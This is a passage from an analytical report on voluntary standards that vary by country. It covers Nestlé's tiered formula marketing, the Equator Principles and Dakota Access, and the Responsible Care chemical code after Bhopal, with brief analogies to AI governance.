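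But Nestlé can protect babies in poorer countries and also stop advertising follow-on formula in rich ones. Nothing in the policy suggests that the first uses up resources needed for the second.

Companies also defend themselves by pointing to local law. After ATNI published its 2024 scores, a FrieslandCampina executive told Vitafoods Insights that ATNI's criteria "differ from local codes and laws". He was right. ATNI measures conduct against the Code and does not check whether companies obey national law, so a company can obey the law everywhere it sells formula and still score badly.

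Critics reply that the Code applies to every country and covers every product added by later resolutions. Save the Children defines it that way, and IBFAN accuses Nestlé of refusing to abide by it. The text favours the critics. Kennedy's original request concerned developing countries, but the articles the assembly adopted don't distinguish between rich and poor countries. The Code allows local differences in how it takes effect, but leaves them to governments. Under Article 11.3, companies should conform to the Code's principles and aim at every level, with no exemption for countries where few children die.

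Some of the harm also has little to do with dirty water. ATNI lists a lower risk of obesity for children and of breast cancer for mothers among the benefits associated with breastfeeding. It also cites an estimate from *The Lancet*'s 2023 series on breastfeeding that the world loses $341.3 billion a year by investing too little in protecting, promoting and supporting it. That figure covers much more than marketing, so it can't be used to estimate the value of an advertising ban in Germany, but it makes it hard to argue that only the poorest countries are affected.

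### What companies did in five countries

ATNI's 2024 index covers 18 companies with about three quarters of world sales of breast-milk substitutes. It scores each company's written policy against the Code, and then its conduct in up to five countries: China, Germany, Indonesia, the United States and Viet Nam. In 2023, researchers monitored websites, social media and online shops for eight weeks, and television, radio and print for six months. They also examined the labels of products launched over the previous three years. They counted 1,614 breaches of the Code, 61 percent of them online.

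A company with no breaches in a country scores 100 percent there. One to ten breaches give it 66 percent, eleven to twenty give it 33, and more than twenty give it zero. Nestlé had 17 breaches in the United States and more than twenty in each of the other four countries, so its average score for conduct was 6.6 percent. ATNI's *Nestlé Scorecard BMS Index 2024* (2024) gives the company 35.7 percent for policy. FrieslandCampina had the highest policy score, 64 percent, but scored only 11 percent for conduct. The French company Danone scored 39 percent for policy and 8 percent for conduct.

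These conduct scores are crude, since Danone scored zero with 148 breaches in Indonesia and HiPP, a smaller manufacturer, also scored zero with 23 in China. The raw counts are more useful, especially where a company has a similar share of two markets. Otherwise, larger sales can raise the count by giving researchers more labels and advertisements in which to find faults. Nestlé had 23 percent of the German market and 25 percent of the Indonesian one, and ATNI found 32 breaches in Germany and 84 in Indonesia.

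Indonesia's child mortality puts it in the group where Nestlé promises more, but this result may count less against the tiers than it first seems to, because ATNI counted breaches of the Code and Nestlé promised to follow only part of it. The next table therefore sorts the advertisements and other promotions, excluding labels, by the age of the child each product is meant for. It combines ATNI's figures for all the companies ATNI monitored. By child mortality, Indonesia and Viet Nam are higher-risk, while Germany and the United States are lower-risk. The table omits China, whose figures are closer to the thresholds.

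| What companies promoted | Indonesia and Viet Nam | Germany and the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Infant formula | 23 | 9 |
| Follow-on formula | 8 | 6 |
| Growing-up milk | 380 | 5 |
| A formula brand, with no product or age given | 142 | 88 |
| Total | 553 | 108 |

Companies hardly promoted formula for the first year of life in either pair of countries. In Indonesia and Viet Nam, it made up 31 of the 553 promotions, while growing-up milk made up more than two thirds. Nestlé's policy leaves growing-up milk to national law in both tiers, so an advertisement for it can breach the Code without breaking any promise Nestlé has made. An advertisement for a brand may also help sell infant formula with the same name, although ATNI did not measure how often that happens.

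The difference between the two standards also shows in Nestlé's own reporting. Nutrition Insight's *Nestlé reports on compliance and actions toward responsible marketing of breastmilk substitutes* (2023) says the company found 96 breaches of its policy in 2022, three quarters of them by businesses under contract to it. ATNI attributed 219 breaches to Nestlé in just five countries. The two counts cover different periods and kinds of evidence, and Nestlé relies mostly on its own staff and systems to find problems. But even with perfect monitoring, Nestlé would have counted fewer breaches than ATNI because it was checking a shorter list of products.

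Digital advertising also creates a problem for promises that vary by country. The World Health Assembly expressed concern about cross-border digital marketing in a resolution. A campaign for follow-on formula that Nestlé may run in a lower-risk country can appear on phones in a higher-risk one, particularly if the two countries share a language.

### Added sugar, which the tiers do not cover

In April 2024, the Swiss investigative group Public Eye and IBFAN reported a difference in the opposite direction. Public Eye's *How Nestlé gets children hooked on sugar in lower-income countries* found that Nestlé's main baby cereals and formula brands in Switzerland contained no added sugar, while most of the Cerelac cereals and Nido powdered milks it sold in poorer countries did. FoodNavigator's *Nestlé accused of adding sugar to baby food in lower income countries* (2024) reports that 108 of 115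 Cerelac products and 21 of 29 Nido products contained added sugar. The highest amount was 6 grams per serving in Thailand, compared with up to 5.2 grams in Ethiopia and 2.2 grams in India.

Nestlé does not sell Cerelac or Nido in Switzerland, so the investigators compared them with its Swiss cereals and milks for the same ages (Roberts, 2024). Nestlé denied applying a double standard. According to MedicalBrief, the company said it sold infant milk products with and without added sugar in many parts of the world and aimed to offer versions without added sugar in every region where it sells infant nutrition.

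That reply does not explain why the sugar-free version was standard in Switzerland but an exception in the countries Public Eye examined. Nestlé then announced 14 new Cerelac varieties without added sugar in India, where the report had lowered its share price. A year and a half after the first report, Public Eye's *Nestlé Africa’s baby food sugar scandal* found that the company was still adding sugar to Cerelac in Africa. This is one campaign group's account of two markets, but it fits the idea that companies improve first where pressure is strongest.

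The findings show that a company can promise more to poorer countries in its marketing policy and still give them less in its products. They do not show that Nestlé broke its policy, which leaves foods for babies over six months to national law in every country.

### Whether the tiers raised standards

The tiers raised what Nestlé promised in countries with weak laws. Where a higher-risk country has no law on formula marketing, Nestlé's policy is the only rule that limits its advertising of formula for a baby's first year. The policy also includes a complaints system and yearly public reports. Nestlé kept and widened its promise even though rivals sold under looser rules or none. In Viet Nam, the local company Vinamilk has 18 percent of the market to Nestlé's 10, and Vinamilk scored zero for both policy and conduct. Only eight of the 18 companies assessed had a marketing policy.

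The promise leaves out growing-up milk, which accounts for almost 40 percent of world sales of breast-milk substitutes and which ATNI expects to grow faster than formula for babies under one. The company could probably afford to keep the promise because it excludes so much of the market, so the case is a weak test of the race argument.

It is less certain whether the tiers changed companies' conduct. Infant formula advertising is scarce in Indonesia and Viet Nam, as one would expect if the companies' policies worked, but ATNI thinks this suggests stricter regulation is working. ATNI's totals also combine companies with and without policies. A better test would compare Nestlé with a rival that has no policy, before and after Nestlé made its promise, in a higher-risk country with no relevant law. On present evidence, the tiers may have reduced advertising of formula for babies under one in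 some countries with weak laws, but national law probably reduced it more.

The rules also excused some conduct in lower-risk countries. Until 2023, Nestlé could promote formula for newborns in a rich country whose law allowed it without breaking its promise, and it can still promote follow-on formula there. ATNI found only six promotions of follow-on formula in Germany and none in the United States, so companies made little use of that freedom, at least during the study. The rules excused far more advertising by leaving out growing-up milk in every country than by being looser in lower-risk ones.

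Nestlé's tiers are based on child death and malnutrition figures, which UNICEF publishes every year and which bear directly on how dangerous formula marketing is in a country. AI has no obvious equivalent to these figures, so a developer that set tiers by local risk would probably have to decide for itself which countries were dangerous.

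## Project finance: banks that defer to local law in some countries

Banks that lend for dams, mines and pipelines also promise more in some countries than in others, but they sort countries by wealth and OECD membership. Under the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for the social and environmental risks of large projects, borrowers in rich OECD countries mainly have to obey local law, while borrowers elsewhere also have to meet an international standard.

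The Equator Principles grew out of criticism banks faced over projects they had financed. In MUFG Bank's *Equator Principles Progress Report 2026* (2026), Herman Mulder, then head of risk management at the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, recalls that critics attacked his bank in 1998 over pollution and human rights violations in a project it had supported. In 2002 he took the problem to Peter Woicke, who ran the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies. That October they brought project lenders together in London, where the bankers found they had all had similar trouble. Ten banks adopted the principles in June 2003.

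The banks had money at stake as well as their reputations. In project finance, the lender relies on the project's own revenue for repayment. A bank that finances a pipeline this way is repaid from the fees for moving oil, so it can lose money if protesters or a court stop the pipeline.

### From application to loan contract

*The Equator Principles* (Equator Principles Association, 2020), the fourth and current version, applies in every country and industry. It covers project finance for projects costing $10 million or more, and some large corporate loans tied to a single project. The bank first puts the project in one of three categories. Category A projects could do significant harm that is diverse, irreversible or unprecedented. Category B projects could do limited harm that is largely reversible and usually confined to the site, and Category C projects could do little or none.

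The borrower then assesses the risks. A Category A project needs a full environmental and social impact assessment, which an independent consultant reviews for the bank. The assessment should cover human rights and climate risks and include ways to reduce the harm or compensate for it. Any project likely to emit more than 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year also needs a study of lower-emission alternatives. The borrower must consult the people affected by any Category A or B project. It must also give them a way to complain about Category A projects and, where appropriate, Category B projects.

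The borrower uses the assessment to draw up a management plan and, if the project falls short of the applicable standard, an action plan for closing the gap. The loan contract includes both plans as covenants, which are promises the lender can enforce. The borrower must also obey local environmental and social law, follow the plans during construction and operation, and report at least once a year. If the borrower breaks a covenant, the bank works with it on a remedy and may declare a default after an agreed grace period. The bank's voluntary commitment thus becomes legally binding on the borrower, but people living beside the project cannot enforce it because the principles create no rights for anyone.

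### The country rule

The standard a project must meet depends on which country it is in. In Non-Designated Countries, it must meet the IFC's Performance Standards and the World Bank Group's guidelines on environment, health and safety. The eight Performance Standards cover subjects such as labour, land acquisition, biodiversity and Indigenous peoples. In Designated Countries, a project must at least comply with local environmental and social law. In either group, a bank may accept a "justified deviation".

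Suppose a company wants loans for two copper mines, one in Peru and one in Chile, and both would cut farmers off from their grazing land. Peru is not a Designated Country, so the bank would check the company's plan for restoring the farmers' livelihoods against the IFC standard on land. Chile is a Designated Country, so the bank would check that the company had complied with Chilean law, which might require more or less than the IFC standard.

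Designated Countries are supposed to have robust environmental and social governance, laws and institutions, but the banks use a proxy instead of assessing whether they do. According to the Equator Principles website, a country qualifies if it belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and appears on the World Bank's list of high-income countries. The Office of the Equator Principles, which administers the standard, checks both lists every quarter. On 1 March 2026, 35 countries qualified, among them the United States, Hungary and Costa Rica.

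This rule has the same advantage as Nestlé's thresholds, since no bank can designate a country to make lending there cheaper. But national income is a weaker guide to local danger than child mortality, because it is only loosely related to how well a country's laws protect places from projects such as mines. A country can grow richer, join the OECD and move onto the list without changing its environmental laws, and the banks' minimum standard for its people then becomes whatever those laws require.

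The test also applies to a whole country at once, even though its government may control air pollution well but consult Indigenous communities badly. California's SB 53 is narrower and defers only to particular federal reporting rules that a state office has judged good enough.

### The Dakota Access Pipeline

The banks that financed the Dakota Access Pipeline, an American oil pipeline on and near the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's territories, worked under an earlier version of the rule that deferred even more to local law. Under the Equator Principles Association's *The Equator Principles* (2013), a project in a Designated Country automatically met the requirements on assessment, management plans, consultation and complaints if it complied with local law. Projects that harmed Indigenous people needed their free, prior and informed consent only where the IFC standards applied. Bankers use that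 phrase to mean a process of good-faith negotiation that aims at agreement, without requiring unanimity or giving individuals a veto.

Seventeen banks lent money for the $3.8 billion pipeline. *Social Cost and Material Loss* (Fredericks, Meaney and colleagues, 2020) found that the project did only the minimum due diligence required by US federal rules, and that the process was too narrow to assess the social, environmental and cultural effects on the tribe's territories. As the fund manager Hermes explained in *Raising the bar* (2018), US rules do not require informed consent for projects outside "Indian country", land with a particular legal status. Many of the banks followed those rules.

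The dispute became international. Common Dreams (2016) reported that in November 2016 a group of 26 environmental organisations called on the banks to stop funding the pipeline and wrote to the Equator Principles Association that they were "astonished" to find more than a dozen of its members in a $2.5 billion credit agreement.

Some of the strongest evidence against relying on US law came from the lenders. Citi and Toronto-Dominion, two of the lead banks, undertook an independent assessment. According to Hermes Investment, it found that the American approach to consulting Indigenous communities did not meet the IFC's standards, partly because the consultation had too little governance. Citi's chief executive apologised for not having considered earlier whether the tribe had given its consent. The lenders also retained the law firm Foley Hoag to write a report on good practice, possibly as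 part of the same assessment. The firm concluded that complying with the law would probably not be enough for companies to win public acceptance.

The IFC standard requires Indigenous people's consent when a project affects land they traditionally own or customarily use, whatever the land's legal status. Applying it might not have stopped the pipeline, but it would have given the banks a reason to examine the consultation closely before they lent.

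The claim that the Dakota Access pipeline complied with local law is open to doubt. A federal district court in Washington, D.C., found the project's environmental assessment inadequate (Foley Hoag, *DC District Court Determines That Dakota Access Environmental Assessment Was Inadequate*). A bank that defers to local law has to judge compliance before it lends, but a court may not rule until much later.

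Because the banks had deferred to local law, they also had little influence once the protests began. A lender can declare a default if the borrower breaks a covenant, but this borrower's environmental and social covenants mainly required it to obey American law. As long as it appeared to be doing so, the banks had no breach to act on. Some sold their shares of the loans after pressure from investors, but this did not change the pipeline's route.

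### What the fourth version changed

In May 2017, ten banks from the Netherlands, France, Spain and Italy wrote to the association asking it to stop assuming that projects in rich countries need less scrutiny. They wanted the IFC standards to apply everywhere. The campaign group BankTrack published the letter with *Ten Equator banks demand decisive action on Indigenous peoples following DAPL debacle* (2017), which reports that five of the ten had lent to the pipeline. None of the four lead banks signed, although Citi had acknowledged in its own reporting that American consultation fell short of international standards.

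The association's leaders acknowledged the problem four days before the date of the banks' letter. Their *Statement from the EP Association Steering Committee* (2017) said that members had considered the split between the two groups of countries "extensively" for the 2013 version and that it remained challenging. Members met in São Paulo that October, and the association then announced a revision. The *EP Association Annual Meeting 2017 Outcomes* (2017) said that the IFC standards would remain the main benchmark for Non-Designated Countries, which already suggested that the split would survive.

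The table compares the rules for a project in a Designated Country before and after the revision, which took effect in October 2020.

| | 2013 version | 2020 version |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Local law | Local law |
| Local law automatically satisfies the rules on assessment, management plans, consultation and complaints | Yes | No |
| Use of the IFC standards | The bank may add requirements | The bank must consider whether any of them could serve as guidance |
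| Projects with the most serious effects on Indigenous peoples | Local law decides whether they need consent | A consultant compares the consultation with local law and the IFC standard |

The law firm Milbank told clients in *The New Equator Principles* (2020) that projects in the United States could no longer rely on the old assumption about local law. The Equator Principles Association called the new benchmark for Indigenous peoples a "substantial move", according to Global ELR's *Equator Principles Association Adopts Equator Principles 4* (2019).

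Campaigners thought the change was much too small. In criticism collected in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *New set of Equator Principles fails to act on indigenous rights*, NGOs said the banks still had not clearly committed to Indigenous peoples' right to withhold consent and could go on financing new coal plants.

Both descriptions are accurate. A bank must now find out how far the consultation fell short of the IFC standard, even for a project in Ohio or Norway. But if the borrower has negotiated in good faith and it is still unclear whether the community agreed, the bank decides whether to treat the gap as a justified deviation. If the 2020 rules had applied to Dakota Access, a consultant would probably have reported the gap before the banks signed, but the banks could still have gone ahead. The ten letter-writers had asked for all eight IFC standards to apply in every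 country, but the rules require only a comparison with one of them and consideration of the other seven.

The revision did not change the test for designation. Shortly before the new version took effect, 28 civil society organisations objected in *Removal of Designated Country Status during Global Pandemic* (2020) that governments were changing their policies in response to COVID-19, citing an executive order the US president had issued in June. They called the distinction between the two groups of countries arbitrary in those circumstances. A quarterly check of income and OECD membership does not show whether a government has loosened its environmental reviews, so a country can keep its designation after losing the protections that were meant to justify it.

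### Whether the principles improve projects

If deference to local law had lowered standards, projects in Designated Countries should have turned out worse than similar projects elsewhere. Dakota Access fits that prediction, but it is a single case that attracted attention because it went badly.

The banks' own evidence is mostly testimony. Mulder told MUFG Bank that adopting the principles made ABN AMRO's due diligence broader and much better. Woicke argued that a bank does more good by staying in a risky project and insisting on safeguards than by leaving it to others. Both men helped found the scheme, and MUFG Bank, which interviewed them, was a lead lender to Dakota Access under an earlier name. Their account of banks' procedures is believable, but it doesn't establish what happened to the people living near the projects.

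*Tracking the Equator Principles* (2026) describes a 2020 BankTrack study of 37 projects that banks had financed under the principles in high-risk sectors such as oil, gas, mining and hydropower. BankTrack looked for evidence that each project had a process for consulting people and a way for them to complain, both of which the principles call for. It found no evidence of one or both in 24 projects (65 percent), including 16 where it found neither. A second study of nine projects found that people in affected communities considered the consultation unsatisfactory and could not get redress.

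These figures suggest that banks often fail to secure what they promise, or at least to make it visible. A complaints procedure that BankTrack could not find may still exist, but it is of little use if local people cannot find it either. The study did not compare these projects with ones financed by banks outside the scheme, so it cannot show whether the principles helped. BankTrack also chose sectors where it expected trouble.

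The stricter international standards do not guarantee a good project either. BankTrack has published detailed reports on four projects that it considers non-compliant, and three of them are entirely in Non-Designated Countries: coal plants in Bangladesh and Indonesia, and an oil pipeline through Uganda and Tanzania. Its page on the principles also lists about fifty contested projects, roughly a quarter of them in countries that are now Designated. These counts do not give failure rates, because we do not know how many projects the banks financed in each group, but they make it hard to argue that the IFC standards solved the problem and deference to local law created it.

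A better study would follow similar projects in both groups of countries, ideally in a country that had just moved from one group to the other, where the banks' minimum standard had changed but the law had not. This would be difficult with the published data, because banks report how many loans they make in each group but need a client's consent to name a project. The Office of the Equator Principles does not verify what members report or whether they apply the principles, according to its page *Signatories & EPFI Reporting*. Full members must undergo an independent review at least once every three years, but it covers only a sample of transactions and mainly examines the bank's management procedures.

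### The departure of the American banks

JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo, four of the largest US banks, left the Equator Principles in March 2024. Citi had helped to write the original principles. Citi and Wells Fargo cited a restructuring of the organisation (Jessop, Binnie and Kerber, *JPMorgan, Citi, Wells, BoA are no longer signatories to the Equator Principles*, Reuters, 2024). Devex's *Major US banks leave global environmental and social standards group* also mentions changes to the organisation's governance and its rules for signatories. The association's legal entity was dissolved the same year. JPMorgan's spokesperson said the bank now had enough expertise of its own and was "never bound by third-party dictates". Bank of America said it would keep the aims of the principles in its risk policy.

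None of the four departing banks mentioned politics or complained about the stricter treatment of American projects since 2020. But Republican politicians had been suggesting for some time that membership of environmental initiatives could breach antitrust law, and Jessop and colleagues described the departures as the latest in a series that began after those warnings. Political pressure therefore probably contributed, though a bank tired of new membership rules might have left anyway.

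All four said that the principles would continue to inform their lending, so their practice may have changed little, but they are no longer obliged to follow them. Wells Fargo promised to consider the principles "where we deem appropriate". A bank outside the scheme doesn't have to publish an annual report or get an independent review, so outsiders now have to rely on these banks' own statements about whether they still apply the IFC standards to a project such as a dam in Laos.

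Other lenders did not follow the American banks out in large numbers. According to BankTrack, membership fell from 138 to 126 by June 2026. Many of the losses came in 2024, though the Nordic bank Nordea left as late as April 2026. The Equator Principles (2026) news page lists several new members announced since the American banks left, including Germany's Commerzbank in 2025 and the Swedish export credit agency in September 2026. In a simple race to the bottom, the exit of such large competitors should have led many more lenders to leave. That may not have happened because the departing banks kept similar policies, so leaving would have given them little competitive advantage.

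The remaining members have become careful about antitrust law. The Equator Principles website now stresses that each bank makes its own decisions and that nobody may propose a collective boycott of a client, sector or project. American AI developers could face the same problem, since Felstead's worry about safety agreements between rivals is also about antitrust law.

Letting the standard vary by country did not protect the scheme from this pressure. The banks' country rule depends on where a project is built, so it can accommodate a government that wants its own law applied to a pipeline on its territory. Republicans objected to American banks joining such initiatives at all, and a bank could respond only by defending its membership or leaving.

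## Chemicals: one charter carried out by national associations

Chemical companies in dozens of countries share a voluntary safety code, Responsible Care, but national trade associations decide what it requires of their members. The American association adopted the code after a disaster at a US company's plant in India. The disaster raised the question of whether the company had accepted lower standards there than at home.

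### The disaster at Bhopal

On 2 December 1984, more than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic ingredient of some pesticides, escaped from a plant in Bhopal, India, according to the National Academies' *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012). The gas killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, which also made MIC in the town of Institute, West Virginia.

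Campaigners accuse Union Carbide of a double standard. According to Sathyu, in *Double standards of safety*, the company gave its Bhopal plant fewer safety systems than its plant in Institute, West Virginia, used ordinary steel instead of stainless steel, and stored the methyl isocyanate in a few very large tanks. Sathyu says these choices together saved about $8 million.

Union Carbide blames the leak on sabotage by a single employee. The trade magazine Design World gives negligence by the plant's operators as the other main explanation, and says both accounts include a lax safety culture, poor maintenance and inadequate training. If so, the dispute is more about what caused the leak than about the condition of the plant. Even if the cause was sabotage, the complaint about the design would still stand, because smaller tanks or better safety systems might have limited the damage.

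The company also had to explain why the same thing would not happen at its plant in Institute, West Virginia. *The Crime of Union Carbide*, a text on a campaign website, quotes the company's vice-president Jackson Browning, who pointed to its experience at Institute and its understanding of the process. But Bhopal used Union Carbide's technology too, so understanding the process can't have made Institute safer. Institute then had its own leak in the mid-1980s, and in 2008 an explosion hit the site, by then owned by Bayer. Bhopal may well have been the worse plant, but the American plant was not a safe standard to copy.

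People also disagree about who was responsible for conditions at Bhopal. In *Lessons from the Bhopal chemical-spill disaster*, Hicks complains that the usual account of corporate greed omits the Indian government's control over Union Carbide's presence in the country. *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters* holds the parent company accountable, through its subsidiary, along with the governments of India and the state of Madhya Pradesh. The Center for Public Integrity reported that an Indian court in 2010 convicted seven former executives of the subsidiary of causing death by negligence and sentenced them to two years in jail. That verdict concerned the Indian managers and does not settle whether the parent company had approved a cheaper design.

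Union Carbide paid a $470 million settlement, or a few thousand dollars per affected family, according to Scientific American's *26 Years after Bhopal*. Payouts that small weaken a company's incentive to take care, as in the fraud-filter example.

### How the code spread

The Canadian chemical industry started Responsible Care in 1985. By 2000, 45 countries had versions of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop's study of the Canadian programme. Britain's Chemical Industries Association adopted it in 1989 and had made it compulsory for members by 2000 (Process Engineering, *Responsible Care racks up ten years of action*, 2000).

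The US Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, also adopted it in 1989. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little on its own to improve its reputation. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found such codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

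The original American version had ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. It listed what companies had to do but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how large the reduction should be. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. AI developers have similar freedom under the Seoul commitments, which let each company set its own risk thresholds.

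### What the Global Charter leaves to each country

The International Council of Chemical Associations (ICCA) later wrote the *Responsible Care Global Charter* for companies to sign directly. The charter mentions the chance to make the national programmes more consistent. Since a revision in 2014, signatories have committed to six things, including managing chemicals safely, continuously improving how they protect people and the environment, and working with others to promote chemical safety. According to ICCA's *Responsible Care Status Report 2018*, more than 590 companies had signed by November 2018, and they represented 96 percent of the world's largest chemical companies.

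National associations still decide the details. ICCA's *Responsible Care Global Overview* (2022) says that requirements vary from region to region, but it also sets milestones for the associations.

Outside certification is the clearest difference. The American Chemistry Council requires every member to have a management system for health, safety, security and the environment. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) describes how members get it certified. Accredited auditors visit the company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company renews the certificate every three years. The company can choose between the association's own standard and one that adds the requirements of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management.

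In Europe, the regional association Cefic offers a voluntary management framework and a voluntary self-assessment tool. Cefic's *Responsible Care Management Framework Brochure* (2025) lets companies and national associations decide how to carry out the Charter. A company with plants in Texas and Belgium could therefore need an outside audit for its American membership but not for its Belgian one, unless the Belgian association asked for it.

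This arrangement sets a common minimum with local additions, but the minimum is so general that a company would find it hard not to meet it. More than a decade after the American association made certification compulsory, the European framework still had no such requirement. National variation has therefore not led every association to adopt the strictest rule, though looser rules abroad did not stop the American association from tightening its own.

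### Joining for the name

Until the 2000s, the American association had little control over whether members carried out the code. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited how far competitors could punish one another. The association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it never expelled a member for failing to meet the code.

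A code without penalties can attract companies that want the name without doing the work. The following numbers are invented.

| | Cleaner company | Dirtier company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of belonging to the scheme | 3 | 5 |
| Cost of carrying out the code | 2 | 8 |
| Cost of adopting it only on paper | 1 | 1 |

The name is worth more to the dirtier company because campaigners, courts and regulators are more likely to target it. If outsiders can't tell whether a company carries out the code, the dirtier company joins and only pretends to, which gains it 4. It would lose 3 overall if it carried out the code. The cleaner company gains 1 if it carries out the code and 2 if it only pretends to.

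If the cleaner company honestly does the work anyway, but scandals at other members halve the value of the name, the cleaner company loses 0.5 a year by staying and has a reason to leave. The dirtier company still gains 1.5. If an auditor could expose members that don't do the work, and the association were willing to expel them, the dirtier company would stay out and the cleaner one would gain 1 by doing what it promised.

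Lenox discusses these problems as adverse selection, in which the wrong companies join, and moral hazard, in which members shirk after joining. King and Lenox add that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen", because it can make a careless company look much like a careful one. Without a shared code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences.

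The American data partly support this account. In 1990, members polluted more than other companies, even after King and Lenox adjusted for the size of their plants and what they made. But the code became a condition of membership in an association founded in 1872, so most members had joined for other reasons. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 are a better test. They were also dirtier than companies that stayed out, but so were the companies that left, and King and Lenox found no rush of dirty companies into the scheme. Members were clearly dirtier than other companies, but there is less evidence that the code attracted dirty companies.

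### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox could study conduct because US law requires plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and branch of the industry. They counted a company as improving if its plants' emissions fell relative to that prediction.

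Members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was statistically significant but small, at 0.045 points a year on a scale where companies' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox used a method that allows for lasting differences between companies. That method relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Neither method showed that membership helped.

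King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the code began. Non-members' yearly rate of emissions reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, and members' by only about 2. They suggest that the code may have improved non-members more, perhaps by drawing attention to them. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully at the start, which would make them look dirtier than they were. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could improve a great deal and still fall behind. Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

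A comparison of members with non-members can mislead if the companies that join differ in ways the data don't capture. For example, companies that find pollution hard to reduce might join to get help. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. If pressure over a plant in New Jersey leads Dow Chemical to join, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. The Louisiana plant's pollution after joining is then better evidence of the code's effect. The method fails if Dow uses what it learned in New Jersey to clean up the Louisiana plant, and statistical tests can't completely rule that out.

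In an early draft covering 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, the two economists found no significant average effect on pollution per employee. Their estimates ranged from a 2 percent reduction to a 12 percent increase. The 2013 published version covered 3,278 plants and found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the scheme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by 4 percent a year, so the increase would cancel about four years of progress. The size of the increase is uncertain because the result changed so much between versions. The conclusion that the code did not reduce pollution is more secure because both versions support it.

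The code may have worked better against accidents than against pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found results favourable to the code. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops production, so a company gains from adopting its competitors' safety methods even if nobody checks, whereas much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If this explanation is right, an unenforced code works best where a company would suffer from its own carelessness, and an AI developer might share methods for preventing theft of its models more willingly than it would pay for protections that mostly benefit others.

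These studies all cover the United States, so they don't show whether countries with stricter versions of the code had cleaner plants. An Australian report, Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, also identified collective action problems in Responsible Care, which suggests that the weakness was not limited to the American version. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers* reports a 6 percent reduction in hazardous air pollutants, but the figure covers only members, so it doesn't show whether they did better than non-members. Comparing AI companies is even harder, because no public register records how often their safeguards fail.

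### What outside certification changed

In 2002, the American association announced a reform. By then, laws covered 75 percent of the activities in its original code, up from 13 percent in 1988, so members were earning less and less credit for following the code. Compulsory outside certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete its first audits by the end of 2007.

This looked like the remedy the earlier research had called for. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King lists impartial evaluation among the features of effective schemes and says his work with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise.

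Later studies did not find the improvement he expected. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' plants with others before and after the change, using 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either, in a sample of 1,136 plants over the same years. Serious accidents are rare, so that study could have missed a modest improvement. The emissions study is less likely to have missed one, because plants report emissions every year.

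The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They certify that a company has a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the scheme sets no limit on what a plant may emit, so a company with modest goals and good records can pass. An AI developer with a weak safety framework could likewise pass an audit that checks only whether it followed that framework.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up to regulate themselves. The institute twice gave its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Its members therefore had to worry about the regulator's response as well as their competitors' opinion of them. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition, so its success may not carry over to chemicals or AI.

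### Whether one strict standard pays

Responsible Care leaves a multinational free to go further and apply one strict standard at all its plants, though the race model predicts a penalty for doing so. In *Do Corporate Global Environmental Standards Create or Destroy Market Value?*, Dowell, Hart and Yeung (2000) looked for that penalty among US multinationals operating in poorer countries. They compared companies that used a single strict environmental standard worldwide with companies that followed weaker local ones.

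The companies with the strict standard had higher market values, even after allowing for physical assets, capital structure and how multinational each company was, according to *Tough Environmental Standards Yield Unexpected Profits for Multinationals, Study Reports* (2000), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Dowell and colleagues concluded that a global standard does not depress a company's value, and warned developing countries that lax rules might attract poorer-quality, less competitive companies.

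The result counts against the idea that a strict standard ruins a company, since many valuable companies had one. But it doesn't show that the standard made them valuable. A profitable company can more easily afford to upgrade its plants abroad, so the value may have come first. Good managers might also produce both high profits and clean plants, and the study's controls don't measure good management. edie's *Tough environmental standards lead to high profits* reported that Dowell and colleagues could not establish that strict standards in one year led to a higher value in the next.

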